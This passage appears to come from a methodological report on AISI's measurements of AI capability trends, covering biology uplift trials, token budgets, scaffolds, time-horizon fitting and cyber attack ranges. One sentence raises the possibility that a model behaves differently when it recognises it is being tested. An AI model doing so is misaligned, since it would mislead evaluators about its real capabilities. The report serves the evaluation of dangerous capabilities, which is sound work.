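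On the main outcome, completing the whole set of core tasks, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded (about four people out of 77), against 6.6% of the internet group (about five out of 76). The p-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A rough calculation from these counts puts the AI group's odds of success at 0.2 to 3 times those of the internet group, so a doubling of the odds is possible, but an effect as large as 4.7 looks unlikely on this measure.

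There were signs of a smaller benefit. Active Site, which ran the trial, found that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 narrower measures, although this trend was not statistically significant. Because the same people produced all the results, a slightly stronger group could come out ahead on nearly every measure even if the AI did not help.

The two studies are compatible, because writing a good protocol and carrying it out are different tasks, and AI could help a lot with the first and little with the second. A study described by Scale AI fits this explanation. Non-experts with AI beat an internet-only group on nearly all of its biology tasks, and beat experts on several benchmarks, but all the work was done on a computer. Pencharz and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that written tasks leave out trial and error, and that it was unclear whether scores on them could stand in for success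 in a laboratory.

AISI has also reported from internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because some novices in the 2025 trial succeeded without AI, and people who use a model more may simply be more persistent.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more with laboratory work. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat the trial with later models, similar participants and the same tasks, which would take weeks each time. In December 2025, AISI said it aimed to publish more of its own research on how AI use affects laboratory work.

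## Running old and new models under the same conditions

A model's score on a task depends partly on how much text AISI lets it process, which tools it has, and how many attempts it gets. AISI can test a model from 2024 and one from 2026 under the same conditions, or it can tune the conditions to get the best performance from each. Fixed conditions are better for measuring a trend, because a change in the score then comes from the model or from chance. But they may hide much of what the newest models can do, and a government needs to see those models' best performance to judge how dangerous they are.

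AISI gives every model in its series of cyber time horizons the same simple scaffold and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimated, for example, that with this budget Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that are like those in AISI's suite and take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI acknowledged that the token cap and the simple scaffold both make its estimates of what models can do too low.

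The cap is tighter than it sounds because an agent normally rereads its instructions and most of what it has done so far at each step. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, count this input towards the budget along with everything the model writes. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts it even when the developer's computers have stored it from an earlier step. An agent that rereads 50,000 tokens at each step will use up 2.5 million in about 50 steps.

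AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models, and because without it the newest models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate their time horizons. Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At $10 each, ten attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $7,000 per model. Cyber ranges are more expensive. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

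### What a larger budget adds

Until late 2025, a low cap made little difference because many models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. For the March study, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025 with much higher limits: 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI also used compaction, in which software condenses earlier work so that the agent can continue when its memory is full. All the models did better with more tokens, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

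AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If g is that number, then:

success with T tokens ≈ success with T₀ tokens + g × log₂(T ÷ T₀)

AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so the gain per doubling, g, is about 5.4 percentage points. Another 5.4 points would require a total of 100 million tokens, and the next 5.4 would require 200 million, so each gain takes more additional tokens than the one before.

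The pattern was similar on longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and there was no sign of a plateau. Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22, which AISI equated to about six of the 14 hours it then thought a human expert would need. (It later raised that estimate to 20.)

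AISI did not test all seven models under the same conditions. It stopped the two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 10 million tokens, so the full 18-month trend can be measured only at that budget. It ran three of the later models an average of 15 times up to 10 million tokens, but only five times up to 100 million. In July 2026, AISI published range results that are much better for comparing models, with ten runs per model and a limit of 100 million tokens for all of them.

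McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, carried out the broadest study. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Adding AISI's existing results from its cyber tasks and "The Last Ones" brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same scaffold and made ten attempts at each task, with up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved.

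The researchers recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first succeeded. They could then calculate its score at any smaller budget by counting only the successes within that budget. This is useful for a trend report because one set of long runs shows both what a model can do with a large budget and how it compares with older models at 2.5 million tokens. The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a lower cap.

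The table shows how much models gained on average when the budget rose from the top of other evaluators' typical range to this study's limit.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
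| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on software look much larger in *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of this research from around the start of July 2026. AISI wrote that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both results can be true because many evaluators already allow several million tokens for software tasks, so most of the improvement comes before the table's starting point.

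The 25% gain on TerminalBench is also probably relative. AISI gave a similar figure of 22% for Humanity's Last Exam, which cannot mean 22 percentage points if the average gain over an even wider range of budgets was 11.9 points. Models averaged about 66% on TerminalBench with 10 million tokens, so a relative gain of 25% would put their average at about 53% with 1 million.

More tokens barely improved performance on HealthBench. AISI thinks they help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. It also noted in March that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not benefit from very large token budgets.

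An evaluator cannot tell whether a token budget is too small just by counting how often models run out of tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymous model hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a public set of cyber tasks. But its success rate at different budgets suggested that it was wasting tokens and that a larger budget would not have helped much.

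### Why a cap affects long tasks most

AISI also compared the time a human expert needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. It had data on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found that they roughly followed a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If b is 1.0, a task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. Either way, a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine how far ahead the newest models are. For example, no model completed "The Last Ones" until it had at least 30 million tokens.

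AISI illustrated the law by saying that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. These numbers rise much faster than the formula allows. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so even with b at 1.0, a week's work should take only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but AISI's figures rise roughly a millionfold. AISI had not yet published the full analysis, so it is hard to know where the difference comes from.

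The newest models do not fit the illustration either. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's narrow cyber tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. However, AISI warned that individual tasks vary a lot and that the minimum could fall as models improve.

There is good evidence that models are becoming more efficient. McFadyen and colleagues compared AISI's cyber results for the oldest and newest models they covered, from April 2025 and April 2026. They estimate that the share of tasks a model could solve in at least two of five attempts rose by about 49 percentage points, and that the output tokens needed for a task it could solve fell by about three quarters. Under a token cap, a model can therefore score higher either by solving harder problems or by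 solving the same problems with fewer tokens, and a single time horizon does not separate the two.

### How a fixed cap can hide progress

Suppose a developer releases two models a year apart, and AISI measures the time horizon of each with two budgets:

| Budget for both models | Older model | Newer model | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 4 times | 6 months |
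| 50 million tokens | 30 minutes | 480 minutes | 16 times | 3 months |

The larger token budget lengthens the older model's horizon by only half, because that model soon gets stuck. The newer model can use the extra tokens, and its horizon becomes six times as long. Both rows compare the models under equal conditions, but progress looks twice as fast in the second row.

AISI's real results show the same pattern. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The doubling time was 40 to 50 days with the larger budget, compared with 67 to 91 with the smaller one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. The larger budget also raised the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14.

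The 60% figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in it. In May, AISI had said that it could not calculate horizons for the newest models without the cap. In July it used a statistical method that can still produce an estimate when a model solves nearly every task, but the estimate then depends heavily on the method. The evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens is stronger, because the pattern also appears in the raw success rates.

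Other series may have the same bias. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measures cyber time horizons with a budget of 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If its trend agreed with AISI's capped one, that would be only weak evidence that the cap didn't bias AISI's trend.

Neither budget gives a single correct rate of progress, because a low cap is closer to what someone with little money could do and a high cap is closer to what a well-funded attacker could do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range and reporting the whole curve. This is the best solution for new models, but it cannot fix older results if AISI ran the models only briefly and can no longer access them. AISI said in July that it now tests frontier models at several budgets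 and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result.

Readers also need to know which budget an evaluator used, but evaluators often don't report it. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study gave no token limit.

### Tuning the scaffold

The Trends Report describes an experiment in which AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model. AISI changed the tool for running commands, the model's instructions and how the agent organised long pieces of work. With the same 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate.

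AISI was not clear about which tasks it used to measure the ten-point gain. According to the report's text, it measured the gain on a "development set", but the chart's caption says that AISI tuned the scaffold on a separate development set. If AISI measured the gain on the same tasks it used for tuning, ten points is probably too high, because some of the changes may have suited only those tasks. AISI also tested only one model, so the experiment cannot show whether newer models gain more or less from tuning than older ones.

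If AISI tuned only the newest models, it would exaggerate progress. In the invented example, suppose tuning doubles either model's horizon at 2.5 million tokens. If AISI tunes both models, their horizons are 40 and 160 minutes, and growth is still fourfold. If it tunes only the newer one, the horizon appears to rise from 20 minutes to 160, which is three doublings in a year instead of two. The apparent doubling time falls from six months to four entirely because of AISI's tuning.

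Evaluators can easily test newer models under better conditions by accident. They have good reason to work hardest on the newest model, since it is the one governments are worried about, and their tools improve over the years. The simplest protection is to run each new model with both the old scaffold and the new one, and to use only the result from the old scaffold in the trend.

A fixed scaffold can also distort the trend, in the opposite direction from a fixed token cap. AISI compared models in a simple scaffold with outside developers' best agents on SWE-bench, a public software benchmark. The outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, but the gap had narrowed by the time of the Trends Report, so scores in the simple scaffold had risen faster than those of the best agents. AISI could not tell whether newer models need less help, whether the benchmark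 had become too easy, or whether developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the latest models.

How evaluators divide a token budget can also favour some models. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any one of them worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. But newer models generally gained less from it, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse. Requiring every model to split its budget would therefore put the newest models at a disadvantage on some tests.

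Even under identical conditions, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This could distort a trend if newer models are better at recognising tests.

### Repeating each task

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. AISI therefore ran each task 10 times per model for most of the Trends Report, and 20 times for questions with photographs. In the token studies, it usually ran each task five times under each condition.

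Repeated runs matter most when there are few tasks. A cyber range is in effect one very long task, so the number of runs determines how precise the result is. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If both models had the same success rate of about 45%, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. These results show that both models can complete the range, but they are weak evidence that one is better than the other.

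Running each task only a few times also makes it hard to interpret results for single tasks. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Some of this could be chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task on any attempt, and each makes five attempts, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time.

Repeating each task can also show how consistent a model is, which an average score does not. Suppose one model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50%, so they look the same with one attempt per task. With two attempts per task, the first model succeeds both times on half of the tasks, and the second does so on about a quarter.

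*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses a standard formula for this kind of consistency. If a model succeeds in y of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that r new attempts would all succeed is:

C(y, r) ÷ C(n, r)

Here C(y, r) is the number of ways to choose r attempts from y. With seven successes in ten attempts, the chance that two new attempts would both succeed is 21 ÷ 45, or about 47%. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, but an attacker who would be exposed by a failed attempt needs a model that works nearly every time. AISI could calculate both the chance of at least one success and the chance that every attempt succeeds from the repeats it already runs.

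### Choosing a date for each model

Each result in a trend also needs a date. McFadyen and colleagues used the date of each model's first release, as the Trends Report did. They dated Claude Mythos Preview to April 2026, although they used the newer of AISI's two checkpoints. The error is small because AISI had reported results from that checkpoint by mid-May.

Release dates also distort the trend when the delay between finishing and releasing a model grows. Suppose a company finishes two models 12 months apart, and the second has four times the time horizon of the first. The true doubling time is six months. If the company releases the first model one month after finishing it and the second after four months, the release dates are 15 months apart and the doubling time appears to be 7.5 months. A constant delay would not affect the measured rate, but if government reviews before release grew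 longer, progress would look slower than it was. Dating each checkpoint by when the developer finished it would solve this problem too.

If AISI retests a 2024 model with a 2026 scaffold and plots the result in 2024, the chart shows what the model could do in principle rather than what anyone could have done with it that year, because the scaffold did not exist yet. This is the right choice for measuring how much the models themselves have improved, but it would overstate the risk people faced in 2024.

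## Turning test results into a doubling time

To estimate a doubling time from test attempts, AISI calculates how often each model succeeds at each task, fits a curve to estimate each model's time horizon, and then fits a line through the horizons of the best models. Different choices along the way could produce a very different doubling time from the same attempts.

### From attempts to an average score

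Suppose a model attempts each of four tasks ten times and succeeds ten, eight, three and zero times. Its success rates are 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, with a mean of 0.525. The standard deviation of the four rates is about 0.46, so the standard error of the mean is 0.46 ÷ √4, or about 0.23. Two standard errors on either side of the mean give a range from about 0.07 to 0.98. Even after 40 attempts, an evaluator who had only these four tasks would know almost nothing about how the model does on such tasks in general.

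AISI treats each task as an independent observation when it calculates this error. If several tasks are variations on one problem, a model that solves one will probably solve the others, so the true error is larger than the calculated one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine tasks in one family count as three.

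An average score is a poor basis for a growth rate because it cannot exceed 100%, so a model that scores 60% cannot double its score. A time horizon has no fixed maximum and is measured in units of time, which readers already understand.

### From scores to a time horizon

METR's method assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, the curve is:

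probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how sharply the probability of success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the probability of success is one half. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

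Suppose the four tasks above take a human 7.5 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours, ordered from the model's highest success rate to its lowest. The best-fitting curve has a slope of about 1.4 and a 50% horizon of about 69 minutes, although none of the tasks takes 69 minutes. The horizon does not depend on how long the model itself takes.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The probability is 0.8 when β × log₂(h ÷ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so:

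80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(1.39 ÷ β)

In the example, the 80% horizon is about 35 minutes, half the 50% horizon. A gentler slope makes the gap much wider. The table compares two models that both have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Success with a slope of 1 | Success with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 73% | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
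| 2 hours | 27% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 5% | 14% |
| **80% horizon** | **23 minutes** | **12 minutes** |

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.5 to 0.7. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cyber tasks. If the same ratio holds for those tasks, the model's 50% horizon is roughly 64 to 96 minutes. That agrees with the Trends Report, which put the best 50% horizon at over an hour by mid-2025. Comparing the 16 minutes with the hour would wrongly suggest that models had got worse.

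*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a simpler alternative to the logistic curve, in which a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work the task would take a human. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, similar to the logistic result with a slope of 1. But its chance of completing an eight-hour task would be only 0.4%, compared with 5% or 14% in the table. The choice of curve therefore matters most for long tasks, and AISI has the fewest of these.

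Some doublings may also represent more progress than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model was also better than METR's at predicting results that had not been used to fit it.

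On a flat stretch like this, a small gain in ability can add nearly four doublings to the horizon. AISI uses a different set of cyber tasks, which may not have a flat stretch, but Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon is in the middle of that range. AISI could settle whether they do by publishing how difficulty varies with task length in its suite. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

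### From time horizons to a doubling time

To estimate a rate, AISI takes the models that were the most capable at each time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. This is the same as fitting a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂(horizon) = a + (months since the start ÷ D)

D is the doubling time in months, and a sets the starting level. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ D) each year. A doubling time of eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, while one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Over two years the gap widens, with factors of 8 and 34.

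Horizons can grow exponentially when average scores rise steadily. Suppose a suite covers task lengths from one minute to 12 hours, with equal numbers of tasks at each doubling. That range contains about 9.5 doublings, so every ten percentage points added to a model's average score roughly doubles its horizon.

The period an evaluator chooses can affect the doubling time more than a new model does. Suppose six models each set a record when they came out:

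| Month of release | 0 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (minutes) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The horizon doubles every eight months at first, then every four months from month 16. A line fitted to the first five models gives a doubling time of 6.2 months. Adding the sixth model reduces that to 5.7 months. Also dropping the first two models reduces it to 4.0 months, so most of the apparent speed-up comes from starting the line later.

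Real data can also produce more than one doubling time. The Decoder reported that a single Lyptus Research study found cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. Neither figure is wrong, because they describe different periods.

### AISI's changing estimates

AISI has announced its results on cyber time horizons in this order:

| Date of estimate | Models or period | Reliability level | Result |
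|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025, judging by the Trends Report | 50% and 80% | Doubling every 8 months |
| February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | Doubling every 4.7 months |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 added | 80% | Both models well above both trends |

AISI published the eight-month figure in December 2025 but did not publish the 4.7-month figure until May.

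The switch from 50% to 80% reliability could have changed the doubling time. If the 50% horizon rose from 60 minutes to 120 while the slope steepened from 0.6 to 1, the 80% horizon would rise from 12 minutes to 46, almost two doublings instead of one. But in November AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months at both levels, and METR's doubling times at the two levels were also nearly identical. The switch therefore probably does not explain the new figure.

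The new start date could explain much more. March 2023 to June 2025 is 27 months. If horizons doubled every 12 months for the first 18 months and every 4.7 months for the other nine, they would have doubled 1.5 + 1.9 = 3.4 times, or once every 7.9 months on average. In that case, AISI's two estimates could both be correct, with progress speeding up in late 2024 and not changing pace between November and February.

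New models probably account for some of the difference, because the Trends Report covered only models released up to October 2025, while the February estimate could include three more months of releases. Using measured human times for some tasks may also have contributed. AISI has not published the February estimate with the earlier start date, or the November estimate with the later one, so outsiders cannot work out how much each change mattered. AISI called the 4.7 months "already an acceleration" from the November estimate, but the two estimates apparently cover different periods.

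AISI had a good reason to start in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step. If progress changed at that point, a single line fitted to both periods describes neither well. But an evaluator who picks a starting point after seeing the results will tend to pick one that makes the line steep. Publishing the doubling time from both starting points in every update would deal with this.

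The May results are much stronger evidence of new progress. AISI used the same limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same reliability level. If Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025 with a 16-minute horizon, was on the 4.7-month trend, then the trend would have reached an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but that could not explain a gap this large. GPT-5.5, from a different company, also did far better than expected, so a breakthrough at one developer is not enough to explain the results.

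AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend, and it gave no new doubling time. It had changed its doubling time only once, from eight months to 4.7, although The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that AISI had revised its estimates upward twice in a few months.

AISI's July study of token budgets provides the closest thing to a successor, a doubling time of 67 to 91 days (about two to three months), but it covers only models from the previous year and uses a different statistical method. The estimates of 8, 4.7 and 2.5 months are therefore not enough to conclude that the doubling time itself is halving every few months.

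The December results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) cannot extend the trend line because they come from a cyber range. In May, AISI did not use ranges to calculate time horizons because it had only two.

### What "upper bound" means

AISI's Trends Report gives eight months as an "estimated upper bound" on the doubling time. A shorter doubling time means faster growth, so this estimate implies that horizons had grown at least 2.8-fold a year.

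It did not explain why the error runs in this direction. One likely reason is that it dates later checkpoints by a model's first release, which makes the slope too gentle.

However, other errors can make the doubling time too short. Most of AISI's task lengths are experts' estimates. If the experts are right about short tasks but think long ones take twice as long as they do, a real rise from 10 minutes to 40 will look like a rise from 10 to 80. If the rise took 24 months, the doubling time would appear to be eight months instead of 12. An error that doubled every task's length would not affect the doubling time.

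METR ran into a problem of this kind when Kwa and colleagues applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a public software benchmark with estimated task times. They got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. They found that the time estimates were too low, especially for the easiest tasks, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and progress look too fast. AISI's eight months is therefore better understood as a judgment about the most likely direction of error than as a guaranteed limit.

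The endpoints in the Trends Report are too imprecise to confirm the eight-month doubling time, so checking it requires the underlying numbers. A rise from under ten minutes to over an hour is at least sixfold, which over 27 months gives a doubling time of about ten months or less. A doubling time of eight months requires roughly a tenfold rise, for example from seven minutes to 73, which is compatible with AISI's wording.

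### How precise the estimates are

AISI uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in each model's horizon. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the attempts at each task in the same way and recalculates the horizon. AISI repeated this 1,000 times, and its chart shows the ranges that contain the middle 50% and 95% of the results.

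With the four invented tasks, about a third of the draws would leave out the eight-hour task (0.75⁴ = 32%), and the horizon would vary widely between draws. Kwa and colleagues add another level to their bootstrap by drawing families of related tasks before drawing the tasks. AISI mentions drawing only tasks and attempts. If its suite contains groups of similar tasks, its ranges are probably too narrow.

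The bootstrap measures how much the result depends on which tasks and attempts happened to be in the data. It leaves out errors in the human times, the effect of the token limit and the choice of start date. The trend can be less uncertain than the individual horizons. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, and the line will be too high but have roughly the right slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon. The argument is weaker for AISI's newest models, because their horizons depend on a few long tasks that barely affect the older models' results.

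When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. This range is not a confidence interval, and the true uncertainty is probably greater. METR's doubling time of 207 days had a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If AISI's estimate were equally precise in relative terms, its interval would run from about 3.8 to 5.4 months.

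AISI's interval is probably wider than that, because its line covers little more than a year, while METR's covered six. When models come out at a steady pace, halving the period also halves the number of models and makes the standard error of the slope almost three times as large. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven frontier models. Even so, AISI's uncertainty would have to be very large for a doubling time of eight months to fit its results since late 2024. The results are good evidence that horizons grew faster than that in this period, but they are too imprecise to support the second digit of 4.7.

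### When models pass almost every task

A time horizon estimate depends on a model's failures as well as its successes. If a model solves nearly every task in the suite, the fitted curve has to extend past the longest task to reach an 80% or 50% success rate, and tiny differences in the results then change the estimate a lot.

Suppose a model succeeds 97% of the time on two-hour tasks. The table shows the task length at which a logistic curve through that point would fall to 80%, depending on the model's success rate on eight-hour tasks.

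| Success on eight-hour tasks | Successes in 60 attempts | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 19 hours |
| 95% | 57 | about 460 hours |
| 97% | 58 | none, because the curve never falls |

With six long tasks and ten attempts at each, three more successes would multiply the horizon by 24. A full fit also uses the shorter tasks, so it would usually be more stable, but a few extra successes could still change the estimate a lot. AISI had this problem with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, even with the 2.5-million-token limit holding their scores down, so it showed very large upper error bars for them.

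The bootstrap cannot solve this problem. If a model succeeded at all six long tasks on every attempt, every new set the computer draws will also contain no failures on long tasks, so resampling cannot show where the model would start to fail.

Six tasks are also too few to establish a high success rate. Suppose a model reliably solves 80% of the eight-hour cyber tasks AISI might have written and never solves the rest. It would solve all six tasks in a random selection 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Perfect scores on these tasks therefore don't by themselves show that the 80% horizon is above eight hours, though good results on the shorter tasks make that more plausible.

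Leaving such models out of the trend line would hide the fastest progress, but including them would make the doubling time depend on a guess about how they would perform on tasks that do not exist. In May, AISI kept its 4.7-month estimate for progress before Mythos Preview and plotted the new models separately. This was the right decision because the results showed that the models were above the trend but not how far above.

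### Extending the line into the future

AISI describes its exponential curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction or a fixed law. This warning matters even when the curve is extended by only two years, as in the table, which starts with Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | 80% horizon in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 times | 2.1 hours |
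| 5.0 months | 28 times | 7.4 hours |
| 4.7 months | 34 times | 9.2 hours |
| 4.1 months | 58 times | 15 hours |

Projections from the lower and upper ends of AISI's narrow range differ by a factor of two after two years. Yet all these projections may have been too low by May 2026, when Mythos Preview completed AISI's longest task (12 hours) on every attempt. AISI could not have predicted this from its earlier results.

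Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to estimate when models would reach a horizon of one working month. They concluded that most of the uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work, neither of which a bootstrap measures. For example, faster automation of AI research could steepen the trend, and slower growth in computing power could flatten it.

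Even an accurate projection would apply only to tasks like those in the suite. Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests a single skill, so a nine-hour horizon would not mean that a model could do nine hours of a security specialist's job, or break into a defended network that would take an expert nine hours to breach. AISI said its results do not show when models will reach any particular level of capability or how they would perform against defended real-world systems.

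AISI itself also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test it had spent five months building, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, solved it in all 12 attempts.

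## Continuing the series when the tests become too easy

When the best models solve nearly every task in a suite, their scores show that they have passed a certain level of ability but not how far above it they are. A harder suite can measure them again, but its scores are on a different scale. For example, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article that relays OpenAI's figures, reports that the model scored 100% on the original version of a cyber test called ExploitBench and 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Plotting both scores on one line would show a 61-point fall, although the model was the same.

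AISI's narrow cyber tasks became too easy within about a year. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and in April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73% of the time. By May the model was solving the longest tasks in the suite on every attempt.

### From single tasks to long attacks

AISI had started building harder tests well before then. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI was moving from public capture-the-flag exercises to its own cyber ranges because the exercises were too simple and unrealistic, and did not represent the monitoring an attacker would face.

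The first two ranges were "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI reported these results in spring 2026:

| Model | Report | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 runs | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
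| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 runs | not completed in an earlier test |

AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs on "The Last Ones", according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

The average number of completed steps is more informative. On "The Last Ones", Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

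However, the steps are not equally hard. AISI's early estimate was that an expert would need six hours for the first 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, an average of about 16 minutes per step for the first 22 and 48 minutes per step for the last ten. A model that advances from step 12 to step 22 has therefore made a smaller gain, measured in expert time, than one that advances from step 22 to step 32.

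Counting steps can also miss skills that a model never gets to use. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of "Cooling Tower", so its failure revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

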